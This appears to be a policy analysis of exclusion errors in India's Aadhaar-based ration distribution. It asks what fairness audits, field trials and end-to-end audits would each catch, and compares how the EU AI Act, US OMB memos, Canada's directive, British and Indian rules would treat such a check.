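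Access was only part of the reason Amsterdam stopped. The city was running a pilot and had set the model's goals in advance, so it could recognise failure and return to using caseworkers. DWP and Telangana had used their systems for years before the public saw any results, and Telangana had already cancelled the cards.

### What the Dutch and Australian inquiries found

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud and made them repay large sums. Some families lost their homes. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a risk model that flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adjusted itself over time with no meaningful human oversight. An audit comparing how often the model flagged people of different nationalities could have caught the disparity.

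A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the tax authority had often demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and that the courts had long upheld this. An audit of the model would not have caught the problem, because even a model that flagged every nationality equally often would have sent families into the same process. The government resigned in January 2021.

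Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits. The government would then demand repayment unless the student could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

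An auditor could have found these false debts by checking a sample against payslips. But comparing groups might have revealed nothing wrong if the false debts fell evenly on men and women, or on young and old. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would need a change in the law, and that the government went ahead without one.

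## What would a fairness audit of the matching software have caught, and what would it have missed?

A fairness audit of Aadhaar's matching software would have measured how much more often the software rejects farm labourers and old people than everyone else. It would have missed people with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card, people whom officials had deleted from a list, and people whose dealer kept their grain. In Jharkhand, unlinked ration cards seem to have excluded more people than failed scans did, so the audit would have missed most of the problem there. The audit would have been much more useful in Andhra Pradesh, where fingerprints caused most of the early trouble.

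### What the audit would have added

UIDAI already knew that some groups would have difficulty. In November 2011 its director-general, R. S. Sharma, told the magazine Frontline that hard work left manual labourers with poor fingerprints, and that authentication would be a bigger problem than issuing numbers. Ramanathan quoted him in a 2013 article and also noted that people aged 15 to 60 did best in UIDAI's own fingerprint trial.

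UIDAI lacked published error rates for each group, although India tested fingerprint scanners before using them widely. STQC's *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification* describes a government test in Delhi in July 2012. The testers tried 36 combinations of scanner and software on more than 5,000 residents and counted how often each rejected the right person. The rate was 1.5% or less for 29 combinations and above 2% for three. The summary does not break the results down by age or occupation, and few people in a Delhi neighbourhood are likely to do farm work.

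An average rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a product rejects 10% of manual labourers and 1% of everyone else. If labourers make up 5% of the people in the test, the overall rate is 1.45%, which looks good. In a village where 60% of people are labourers, the same product would reject 6.4%. With separate rates for each group, a food department could have estimated before the rollout how many people in each village would need another way to collect their grain.

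### Which audit would find which cause

A laboratory test covers only the software, while in a field trial people use the whole system, including its ordinary scanners, operators and phone lines. NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, a set of slides on the international testing standard, explains why field records are harder to interpret. Field records show how often the system rejected someone, but to calculate a false non-match rate, a tester also has to find out whether each person was who they claimed to be and used the scanner properly.

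Both kinds of test measure errors and speed. Only an end-to-end audit, which counts the people who received the benefit, can show who went without food. The table gives the simplest audit that would reveal each recorded cause of exclusion.

| Cause of exclusion | Simplest audit that would find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worn fingerprints | Laboratory test by group | The software rejects more genuine pairs from labourers |
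| A face that has aged since enrolment | Laboratory test by group | Genuine scores fall as the stored photograph gets older |
| A poor print saved at enrolment | Laboratory test, if it uses the stored prints | New, clean pairs of scans would hide the fault |
| A dirty or unsuitable scanner | Field trial | The laboratory uses good equipment |
| A dark room, or a prompt to blink that the person does not understand | Field trial | The laboratory uses clear pictures |
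| An untrained operator | Field trial | Trained staff take the laboratory scans |
| A weak signal or an overloaded server | Field trial | The laboratory test needs no connection to the shop |
| No Aadhaar number | End-to-end audit | The person cannot attempt a scan |
| A missing or mistyped number on the ration list | End-to-end audit | The person cannot attempt a scan, or the system checks the wrong record |
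| A deleted card or a deactivated Aadhaar number | End-to-end audit | The person has disappeared from the records that a tester would use |
| A dealer who lies about a scan or keeps some of the grain | End-to-end audit | The software may have worked correctly |
| No fallback | End-to-end audit | The harm happens after the software has given its answer |

An end-to-end audit would also find labourers who lost food because of worn fingerprints, but unlike a laboratory test, it could not show why the software had rejected them.

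A field trial finds network faults only if it covers the days and machines on which they occur. As in Delhi, shops in Haryana often could not reach the state's ration server on busy days, according to the Indian School of Business's *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Haryana*. A trial in a quiet week, or one that connected directly to UIDAI, would have missed this. At a meeting in Ranchi in April 2026, UIDAI's regional director, Niraj Kumar, said another problem was that shop devices built for 2G phone networks were incompatible with 4G.

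LibTech India's *Aadhaar, Digital Rights and Welfare Delivery* (2026), a report on that meeting, contains many cases that only an end-to-end audit would find. In Andhra Pradesh, officials had deleted workers from the rural job scheme for reasons such as "unwilling to work". One worker repeatedly failed to get reinstated because their Aadhaar record listed the wrong gender. Drèze presented ten kinds of failure from one block of Jharkhand, including lost Aadhaar numbers, wrong birth dates and frozen bank accounts. Only one of the ten was a high rate of biometric failure. He chose the cases to illustrate different problems, so they don't show how common each one is.

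The best count of exclusions by cause comes from Andhra Pradesh, and it supports the case for a laboratory test. After the state put fingerprint devices in shops in May 2015, its social audit body interviewed 790 people at five shops. Matharu (2015), in *AP detects glitches in Aadhaar-linked PDS distribution*, reports that 400 of them had been unable to get their rations: 290 because of a fingerprint mismatch, 93 because of a mismatch in their Aadhaar details, and 17 because the device failed. A laboratory test might therefore have predicted up to 73% of these exclusions, though dirty scanners or badly placed fingers probably caused some of the mismatches.

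Matharu's article also says that more than half of beneficiaries could not buy rations, but that figure covers only the people interviewed. Across 5,358 shops, 22% of card-holders bought nothing that month, and some of them may not have wanted rations.

Larger surveys often combine the causes of exclusion. The India Forum (2026) cites a 2019 election survey in which 28% of households with ration cards said they had been refused grain because they had no Aadhaar number to show, their biometrics did not match, or there was a technical fault. Among households with a monthly income below 2,000 rupees, 39% said they had lost rations at some point because of Aadhaar problems. A government could not tell from these figures whether to correct its lists, change its software or repair its network.

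### How small losses add up

This invented example follows 1,000 people who are entitled to rations. Each percentage applies to the people who passed the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass | People who pass | People blocked here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an Aadhaar number | 99% | 990 | 10 |
| Has the number linked to the ration card | 97% | 960 | 30 |
| Finds the network working | 98% | 941 | 19 |
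| Matches, after retries | 98% | 922 | 19 |

The share who get through is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922, so the system blocks about 7.8% of people. A test of the software alone would measure only its 2% failure rate among the people who reach it.

Perfect software would help 19 people and leave 59 blocked. A fallback that served half of the blocked people would help 39 and cut the loss from 7.8% to 3.9% without improving the software.

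The fallback would have to work without Aadhaar, because a one-time password or a face check would not help the 40 people who have no number or no link. Even if such methods worked for everyone blocked at the last two steps, they would help only 38 people, slightly fewer than half.

The software can also pass a fairness audit while the whole system treats groups very differently. Suppose it matches 98% of people in both rich and poor households, but 99% of people in rich households have a linked number, compared with 90% in poor ones. If the other steps are the same as in the table, the system blocks 5.9% of the rich group and 14.4% of the poor group. An auditor who compared false non-match rates would find no gap. Something similar may have happened in Jharkhand, where households with no linked number were poorer and less educated than the rest.

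These percentages are only illustrations. In the five shops in Andhra Pradesh, the largest loss occurred at the matching step. The example also omits losses after a successful scan, when a dealer can still keep part of the grain.

### Is Aadhaar a fair precedent for AI?

Aadhaar's scale is one reason to treat it as a precedent. The PDS covers about 800 million people, so wrongly excluding 1% of them would affect 8 million. People who need the food can't choose another provider, and many are too poor to travel repeatedly or hire a lawyer. The matching is also probabilistic, so it will always reject some legitimate recipients. A government that used AI to decide who receives benefits could easily face all of these conditions.

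According to the Pulitzer Center, Rajasthan has employed Deloitte to create digital profiles of residents and families, which officials call "golden records". The state plans to use these profiles, with AI, to estimate incomes and decide who qualifies for food and pensions. The profiles rely partly on Aadhaar data, so an error in someone's Aadhaar record could spread to decisions about every benefit they receive.

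Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare Aadhaar to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software acted on a single faulty sensor. They call both "the pre-AI form" of failures by AI agents, because in each case a system acted on one input that nobody had checked. For Aadhaar, they recommend a mandatory fallback and a complaints body that can overrule the system. The comparison fits the case of a labourer whom a scanner rejects. It fits Jharkhand's mass cancellation of ration cards less well, because officials there knew that Aadhaar numbers were missing and cancelled the cards anyway.

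That cancellation is also the best argument against the precedent. A clerk with a paper list could have applied the rule "no Aadhaar number, no ration card" and excluded the same families. Missed deadlines, misspelt names and dishonest dealers don't involve a learned model either. Auditors can therefore learn little from Aadhaar about problems specific to machine learning, such as a model copying the bias of past investigators, which may have happened in Amsterdam. Fingerprint matching is also easier to test than a fraud model.

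Despite this objection, Aadhaar is a good precedent for harm that arises around a model. A model that decides who receives a benefit also depends on a list of people, a network and an official who acts on its output, and each of these can fail as it did with Aadhaar. Aadhaar is a weak precedent for errors inside the model. It may also make AI look too safe, because a woman whose fingerprint fails learns at once that something is wrong, whereas someone whom a model leaves off a list may never find out.

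### Was the platform, the rollout or the compulsion to blame?

How useful a fairness audit would have been also depends on what caused the failures. Rajesh Bansal, a former UIDAI official, blames the agencies that use the platform. He points out in ThePrint that authentication succeeded 97% of the time for telecom companies and 88% for government services, although both used the same central system.

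His best evidence comes from 2013, when one state began paying pensions and job-scheme wages by fingerprint. Success rates were below 50% at some payment points and above 95% at others, although the people were similar. Bansal's team found that bank agents were typing in a beneficiary's number and scanning someone else's finger. The rules allowed a manual payment after more than five failures, and the agents pocketed the money. The software had correctly rejected those scans. A laboratory test would have found nothing wrong, and an auditor who saw only the failure rates might have blamed the pensioners' worn fingers.

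The 97% is weaker evidence, because telecom customers are probably younger on average than pensioners and less likely to do manual work. India's official auditor also found that the matching software regularly missed its own error targets, so the agencies can't be responsible for every failure. To test Bansal's explanation directly, auditors could confirm the identities of people whose scans fail at ration shops, then scan them again with a good device and a trained operator. If nearly all of them match, Bansal is right about the cause. If the same people keep failing, the platform can't recognise them, however well the agencies do their job.

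Muralidharan and colleagues mostly blame how Jharkhand managed the change. They write that their results do not show that using fingerprint checks against leakage was a mistake, since leakage fell once the state adjusted its grain deliveries. They think more time to link numbers and a generous manual override could have reduced the exclusion caused by the checks. For the larger losses that followed when the state cut those deliveries, they propose a fresh start that ignores dealers' past stocks. A July 2018 paper from ADRI, an Indian research institute, similarly distinguishes linking Aadhaar numbers to a list, which may help clean it up, from requiring a fingerprint for every transaction, which creates a greater risk of exclusion.

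Some early supporters of Aadhaar also came to think the government had moved too fast. Kotwal and Ramaswami (2018), in *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*, describe themselves as former "enthusiastic cheerleaders". They had expected the government to try the technology first in cities, where connections were good and people were used to electronic payments.

The dishonest agents Bansal describes are a serious objection to overrides, because they faked authentication failures so they could make payments manually. But his team caught them by comparing failure rates between payment points, so a state can allow overrides and still watch for abuse. An experiment that gave a working override to randomly chosen shops would best support Muralidharan and colleagues' position on overrides. They would be right if exclusion in those shops fell to its level under the paper system and leakage did not rise.

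Khera and Ramanathan think the fault lies in making Aadhaar compulsory. Ramanathan (2017), in *Coercion and Silence Are Integral Parts of the Aadhaar Project*, calls the project's history one of "coercion, rampant illegality and outrageous contempt of Supreme Court orders". The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* similarly argues that the design holds individuals responsible for the system's failures. On this view, an override is weak protection because the official who denies someone a benefit also controls its use.

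Khera argues in *Aadhaar Failures* that officials rarely use the overrides that exist on paper, and that better implementation would at most return people to where they were before Aadhaar. She adds that 20,000 pensioners in Andhra Pradesh could not get their pensions even though the exemption procedure there worked. This is a real problem for the view that overrides are enough. But she does not say how many pensioners the state had or how many went unpaid before Aadhaar, so readers can't tell from the figure whether the override left out many people or only a few.

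The same critics have reason to worry about what a government would do with a fairness audit. Khera and Sawhney, in *Calling The Bluff On Aadhaar*, observe that when UIDAI admits one failure, it introduces another method that may be just as prone to error. An audit showing that fingerprints fail for labourers could give officials a reason to buy face recognition. A later audit showing equal error rates could then help them defend a compulsory check that nobody needed. UIDAI did promote face checks as the answer to worn fingerprints, although face checks often fail too. Khera and Sawhney still welcomed the official auditor's report, because it came from a constitutional body and confirmed what critics had said for years.

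A fairness audit of the matching software would not have examined whether ration shops need to scan fingers at all. Allu, Deo and Devalkar (2019) conclude in *Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* that states can get most of the benefit by checking biometrics once, when a household registers, because that is when fake and duplicate cards enter the list. For monthly purchases, a state could use a smart card, as Chhattisgarh did, or coupons that people collect in advance after a fingerprint check, as Gujarat did from 2013 to 2017. Their analysis is qualitative, and they say it needs rigorous measurement. A neighbour or dealer could also use someone else's card, so making fingerprints optional could allow more theft.

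The Smartcard programme in Andhra Pradesh doesn't show whether overrides or compulsion mattered more, because fewer than half of its payments used biometrics after two years. Muralidharan and colleagues can call that a generous override, while Khera and Ramanathan could reply that a check most people skip is hardly compulsory. In Jharkhand, the 2017 losses are consistent with blaming the rollout. Losses from the fingerprint checks fell mainly on households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number, and the larger losses from July onwards were worse where dealers had more unsold grain on record. Later evidence gives more support to the critics of compulsion, because people were still losing pensions and food for lack of a fallback years after the Supreme Court had said this must not happen.

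A state could test the question by randomly assigning ration shops to one of two rules. In one group, everyone would have to try a fingerprint first, with a manual override if it failed. In the other, each household could choose between a fingerprint and a card. Researchers would visit households in both groups and compare how many received nothing and how much grain went missing. If more households received nothing under the compulsory rule and leakage was no lower, Khera and Ramanathan would be right that compulsion itself does harm. If the compulsory rule with an override protected people equally well and reduced theft, Muralidharan and colleagues would have the better case.

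## Would today's rules require an audit of a system like Aadhaar?

In the United States, a federal agency that used a check like Aadhaar's to control access to benefits would normally have to test it first. In the EU, the rules on high-risk biometrics would not cover such a check, though the rules on public benefits might. India does not appear to require anyone to test Aadhaar for unequal error rates. The United States, the EU, India, Canada and Britain all lack an explicit requirement that a government count the people its system turned away.

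### The EU's exemption for identity checks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's *Annex III*. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as a street camera that searches a crowd for wanted people. It excludes one-to-one systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

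The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that such systems are likely to have "a minor impact" on fundamental rights. That is reasonable for a phone lock, or for an airport gate with an officer beside it, but not for a ration shop with no fallback, where a false non-match can deprive a family of a month's grain. The preamble also explains that remote identification is high-risk because its errors can affect people unequally by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. NIST's tests of face recognition showed that one-to-one software can have the same fault.

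The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions for remote biometric identification. The system must aim to identify people, must do so without their active involvement, and must compare them with a reference database. Sunita puts her own finger on the scanner, so her check does not meet the second condition.

Aadhaar's de-duplication searches 1.55 billion records, but it probably would not be covered either, because people come to an enrolment centre to have their fingers and eyes scanned. The draft treats a police search the same way when officers photograph a suspect in custody and compare the picture with a database.

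The draft also describes verification more narrowly than the Act does. In the draft's description, the stored biometrics are on the person's own card or device, or in a database encrypted with a key that only the person holds. Aadhaar fits neither case, because UIDAI keeps the records and compares the scans on its own server. A regulator could therefore argue that Aadhaar's check is not exempt verification, but the check would still not be remote identification.

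### Could the EU's benefits category apply instead?

The exemption covers only the biometric category. Annex III separately lists AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission considers either purpose sufficient, and includes systems that deny a benefit. It also includes systems used by private bodies acting for an authority, so a government could not avoid the rules by having ration dealers do the check.

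There is a good case that this category covers a fingerprint check at a ration shop. If the device will not record a sale without a match, Sunita's grain for that month depends on the match. The draft treats linked AI components as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. It also classes software as high-risk if it flags suspicious benefit claims, even when an official makes the decision, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A failed fingerprint check can stop a benefit more directly than a flag can.

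However, the matching software only checks that Sunita is the woman on the list, not whether she is poor enough for rations. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and UIDAI provides the same check to banks and telecom companies. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, and the draft allows this exemption for functions that are genuinely separable from the benefits decision.

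The first reading is better when a failed check stops the benefit, because the check is then hard to separate from the decision to hand over the grain. But the draft does not settle the question, because none of its many examples of systems inside and outside the benefits category is a one-to-one identity check. The guidelines will not be binding, though Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission could remove much of the doubt by adding an example of such a check to the final version.

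Software like Telangana's Samagra Vedika is a much easier case. The draft's list of high-risk systems includes one that checks an application against outside databases and then decides whether the applicant is eligible.

### What the EU would require, and when

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the duties for high-risk systems as amended in July 2026. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. The system's data must suit the people and setting it is intended for, so scans from city office workers would be a poor basis for a system meant for farm labourers.

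The rules are weaker on reporting and field testing. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions it gives to the organisation using it, but need give results for particular groups only "when appropriate". Tests in real-world conditions are optional. The provider must also design the system so that staff can override its output. An override would have helped at Jharkhand's ration shops, but only if dealers were not afraid to use it.

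For benefits systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The system goes into an EU database, but the provider does not have to publish its full test results.

These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them from August 2026, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A European system as old as Aadhaar would have been running for almost 20 years by then.

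The 2026 law also lets developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk list process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company whose fingerprint software is exempt could therefore test it using data on disability, subject to safeguards, but this change does not require the company to run the test.

### The American rules cover biometric access to benefits

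The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, presumes that an AI system is "high-impact" if it controls access, through biometrics or other means, to computer systems that people use to obtain benefits. This covers a face check on a benefits website, and probably also a ration shop's device, since the device is a computer system that gives a household access to its entitlement after a match.

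The presumption applies only if the AI output is a principal basis for the decision. An official who thinks the output is not a principal basis must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the category.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the system with the existing process, including its costs and people's experience of it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Both the tests and the assessment would have been useful in Jharkhand, where the agency would have had to compare the scanner with the paper ration card.

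An agency without access to the code must test the software another way, for example by submitting data and observing the output. Amnesty International could not afford such a test of the product behind Telangana's system, but a government buying the software is in a better position to insist on one.

After launch, the agency must monitor the system for harm, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that does not meet the minimum requirements must stop using the AI. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt.

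The memo does not explicitly require error rates for each group. The impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination, but an agency could do that without reporting how often the software rejects women over 70. The previous memo, from 2024, was stricter on this point. It required agencies to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and to let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

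In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, companies and academics. This shared origin helps explain why many of the requirements survived a change of president.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The State Department provided no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had not published updated inventories.

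Some of the relabelling may have been correct, since the Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But an agency can also avoid the tests by changing a system's label.

The memo has two further gaps. It binds only federal agencies, but states run much of the American welfare system, including the day-to-day administration of food stamps. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the memo would not require a test of a script that cancelled every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number.

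### Canada covers simpler software and publishes more

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. The technology does not have to use machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that make only an intermediate decision, and gives "fuzzy matching" of records as an example. The directive would therefore probably cover the name comparison that could suspend Sunita's rations because one record spells her name "Suneeta".

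It is less certain that the directive covers a one-to-one fingerprint check. The guide mentions biometrics only for selecting people for extra scrutiny, and it excludes routine clerical checks. But at a ration shop, the scanner replaces the dealer's judgment of a customer's identity, and the result affects whether she gets a benefit. On that reasoning, the directive should apply.

It would not cover everything that went wrong in Jharkhand, because the guide excludes systems that apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. If a government wrote "no linked number, no ration card" into a regulation, the software that cancelled the cards might be exempt.

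The directive also covers only systems that a department developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. A Canadian system like Aadhaar from 2010 would have been exempt at first, but would have come under the directive when the government upgraded the system's analytical capabilities, as UIDAI did with its new AI models for fingerprints, faces and irises.

A department must first complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards has its risk score reduced by 15%. The final score places the system at one of four levels.

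Suppose a system scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department also scores 62 for safeguards, the system's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The software may decide alone at Level II, so good answers about safeguards can remove Level III's requirement that a human make the final decision, which is one of the most useful safeguards.

A worse flaw in the instructions is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, the lowest score means the lowest risk, so a department that has never checked how its system performs for disabled people could look safer than one that has checked and found a problem. This rule would have benefited UIDAI, which had not analysed its failed authentications.

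The rest of the directive is stronger. A department must test its data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also publish the impact assessment and information on how well the system works. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that, from Level II upwards, experts must also review the system and the department must publish their review or a plain summary.

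The government must keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. Telangana, which refused to give reporters its code, had apparently not secured such a right.

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit. It does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

### Britain requires a record, and sometimes a test

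British government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with them. The record follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has the department describe what the tool does, what data it uses, who oversees it and what risks the department has identified. A face check that decided whether someone could claim a benefit would seem to need such a record.

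The standard does not require a department to test for unequal error or publish error rates. It also allows departments to withhold details, as DWP did for its Universal Credit model.

Equality law in Great Britain goes further and requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The police had used live face recognition without trying to satisfy themselves that it was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not share its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from their duty and ruled against them.

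The same duty applies to a benefits office, so it could require a department to investigate whether a fingerprint check fails more often for old or disabled people, both of whom the law protects. The law does not protect people by occupation, so farm labourers would have to rely on another protected characteristic. The duty also sets no test method or maximum gap in failure rates between groups, and a court usually examines whether a department has met it only after someone sues.

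### India has guidelines and a voluntary standard

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is also responsible for UIDAI, published India's AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines list fairness among seven principles and recommend risk assessments, ways for people to complain and a national database of AI incidents. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and create no new duty to test a government system. They also encourage developers to combine AI with India's digital public infrastructure, of which Aadhaar is a central part.

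In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, an Indian government standards body, published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor judges how serious the risk of bias is, chooses measures and thresholds, and then tests the system against them. But the standard is voluntary, so UIDAI does not have to use it.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the state, under certain conditions, process personal data to provide benefits without asking for consent each time. Under rules issued in November 2025, officials must limit the data to what is necessary, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, and give people someone to contact. These requirements could help someone whose name is misspelt in one database, but accurate records wouldn't help a scanner read a worn fingerprint.

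The Act places stronger duties on organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries". They must have an audit and a data protection impact assessment every year, and check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. If the government designated UIDAI, an auditor could reasonably ask whether fingerprints fail more often for labourers. But the rules do not require the auditor to ask this, and the findings go to the Data Protection Board, with no duty to publish them. Under the timetable set in November 2025, these duties begin in May 2027.

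The Supreme Court has come closer than the government to requiring a test. In the 2025 case brought by Pragya Prasun, the acid-attack survivor, it ordered regular accessibility audits of digital identity checks at banks and other regulated companies. These audits could reveal that a blind customer can't follow a prompt to blink, but they would not measure UIDAI's false non-match rate. The order also did not clearly extend to ration shops or pension offices.

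No Indian body appears to have a legal duty to test Aadhaar for unequal error rates. UIDAI could do so with the records it holds, and the Comptroller and Auditor General of India could examine the question in another performance audit.

### How other countries received Aadhaar

Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the country's identity law in April 2019, seven months after India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar. The law would have forced residents to enrol and give biometrics, and penalised those who refused. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes relied heavily on Justice Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case, preferring it to the majority's reasoning. The Jamaican case was mainly about privacy and compulsion. The scheme had not started, so the judges had no Jamaican failure rates to consider. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

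In January 2020, Kenya's High Court allowed a new national database to go ahead on condition that the government first put proper regulations in place. It also barred the government from collecting DNA and GPS locations. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members often struggle to get identity papers, had challenged the database, and one of its expert witnesses, Anand Venkatanarayanan, testified about Aadhaar's failures. The judges accepted that some people could be excluded, but did not think this was enough to strike the system down.

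In October 2021 another Kenyan judge halted the rollout of the database's identity cards because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment. The ruling shows that judges can demand evidence before a rollout without deciding whether the whole system is lawful. A data protection assessment may still miss exclusion if it covers only privacy.

In Uganda, campaigners went to court after the harm had begun. In 2022, three organisations challenged the government's requirement that people have a national identity card to get health care or a cash grant for those over 80. They asked for other forms of identification to be accepted, arguing that the requirement shut out people who had no card or whose card had errors, such as a wrong date of birth that made an old woman too young for the grant. People in India faced the same problems with missing Aadhaar numbers and incorrect records.

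Other governments have copied parts of Aadhaar's design. In 2018 the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore began developing MOSIP, a free identity platform that draws on Aadhaar. Countries including the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used it. MOSIP handles enrolment and authentication, but each country obtains its own matching software and scanners and decides which services will require the number. Failure rates and fallbacks can therefore differ greatly between countries that use MOSIP, so each country's system needs its own tests.

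### The rules against five tests

The table shows what each regime would require if it applied to a fingerprint check for food rations. India's law is strongest on the fallback, the only protection it states explicitly, but people often cannot get it in practice.

| Regime | Error rates by group | Field trial | Count of people refused | Fallback | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the benefits category applies | Bias checks required; rates by group only "when appropriate" | Optional | No | Staff must be able to override the system | Database entry, without full test results |
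| EU AI Act, if it does not apply | No | No | No | No | No |
| US federal agencies | Not explicitly | Tests must reflect real-world outcomes | Not explicitly | Fail-safe where practicable; appeal where appropriate | Inventory, waivers and exemptions |
| Canadian federal institutions | Bias testing required, but no set measure | No, but departments must monitor outcomes | Not explicitly | A way to challenge decisions; human decision at Levels III and IV | Impact assessment, expert review from Level II, and information on effectiveness |
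| Britain | Equality duty may require an investigation | No | No | No specific rule | A record, which may have gaps |
| India | Voluntary standard only | No | No | Yes, in law | No |
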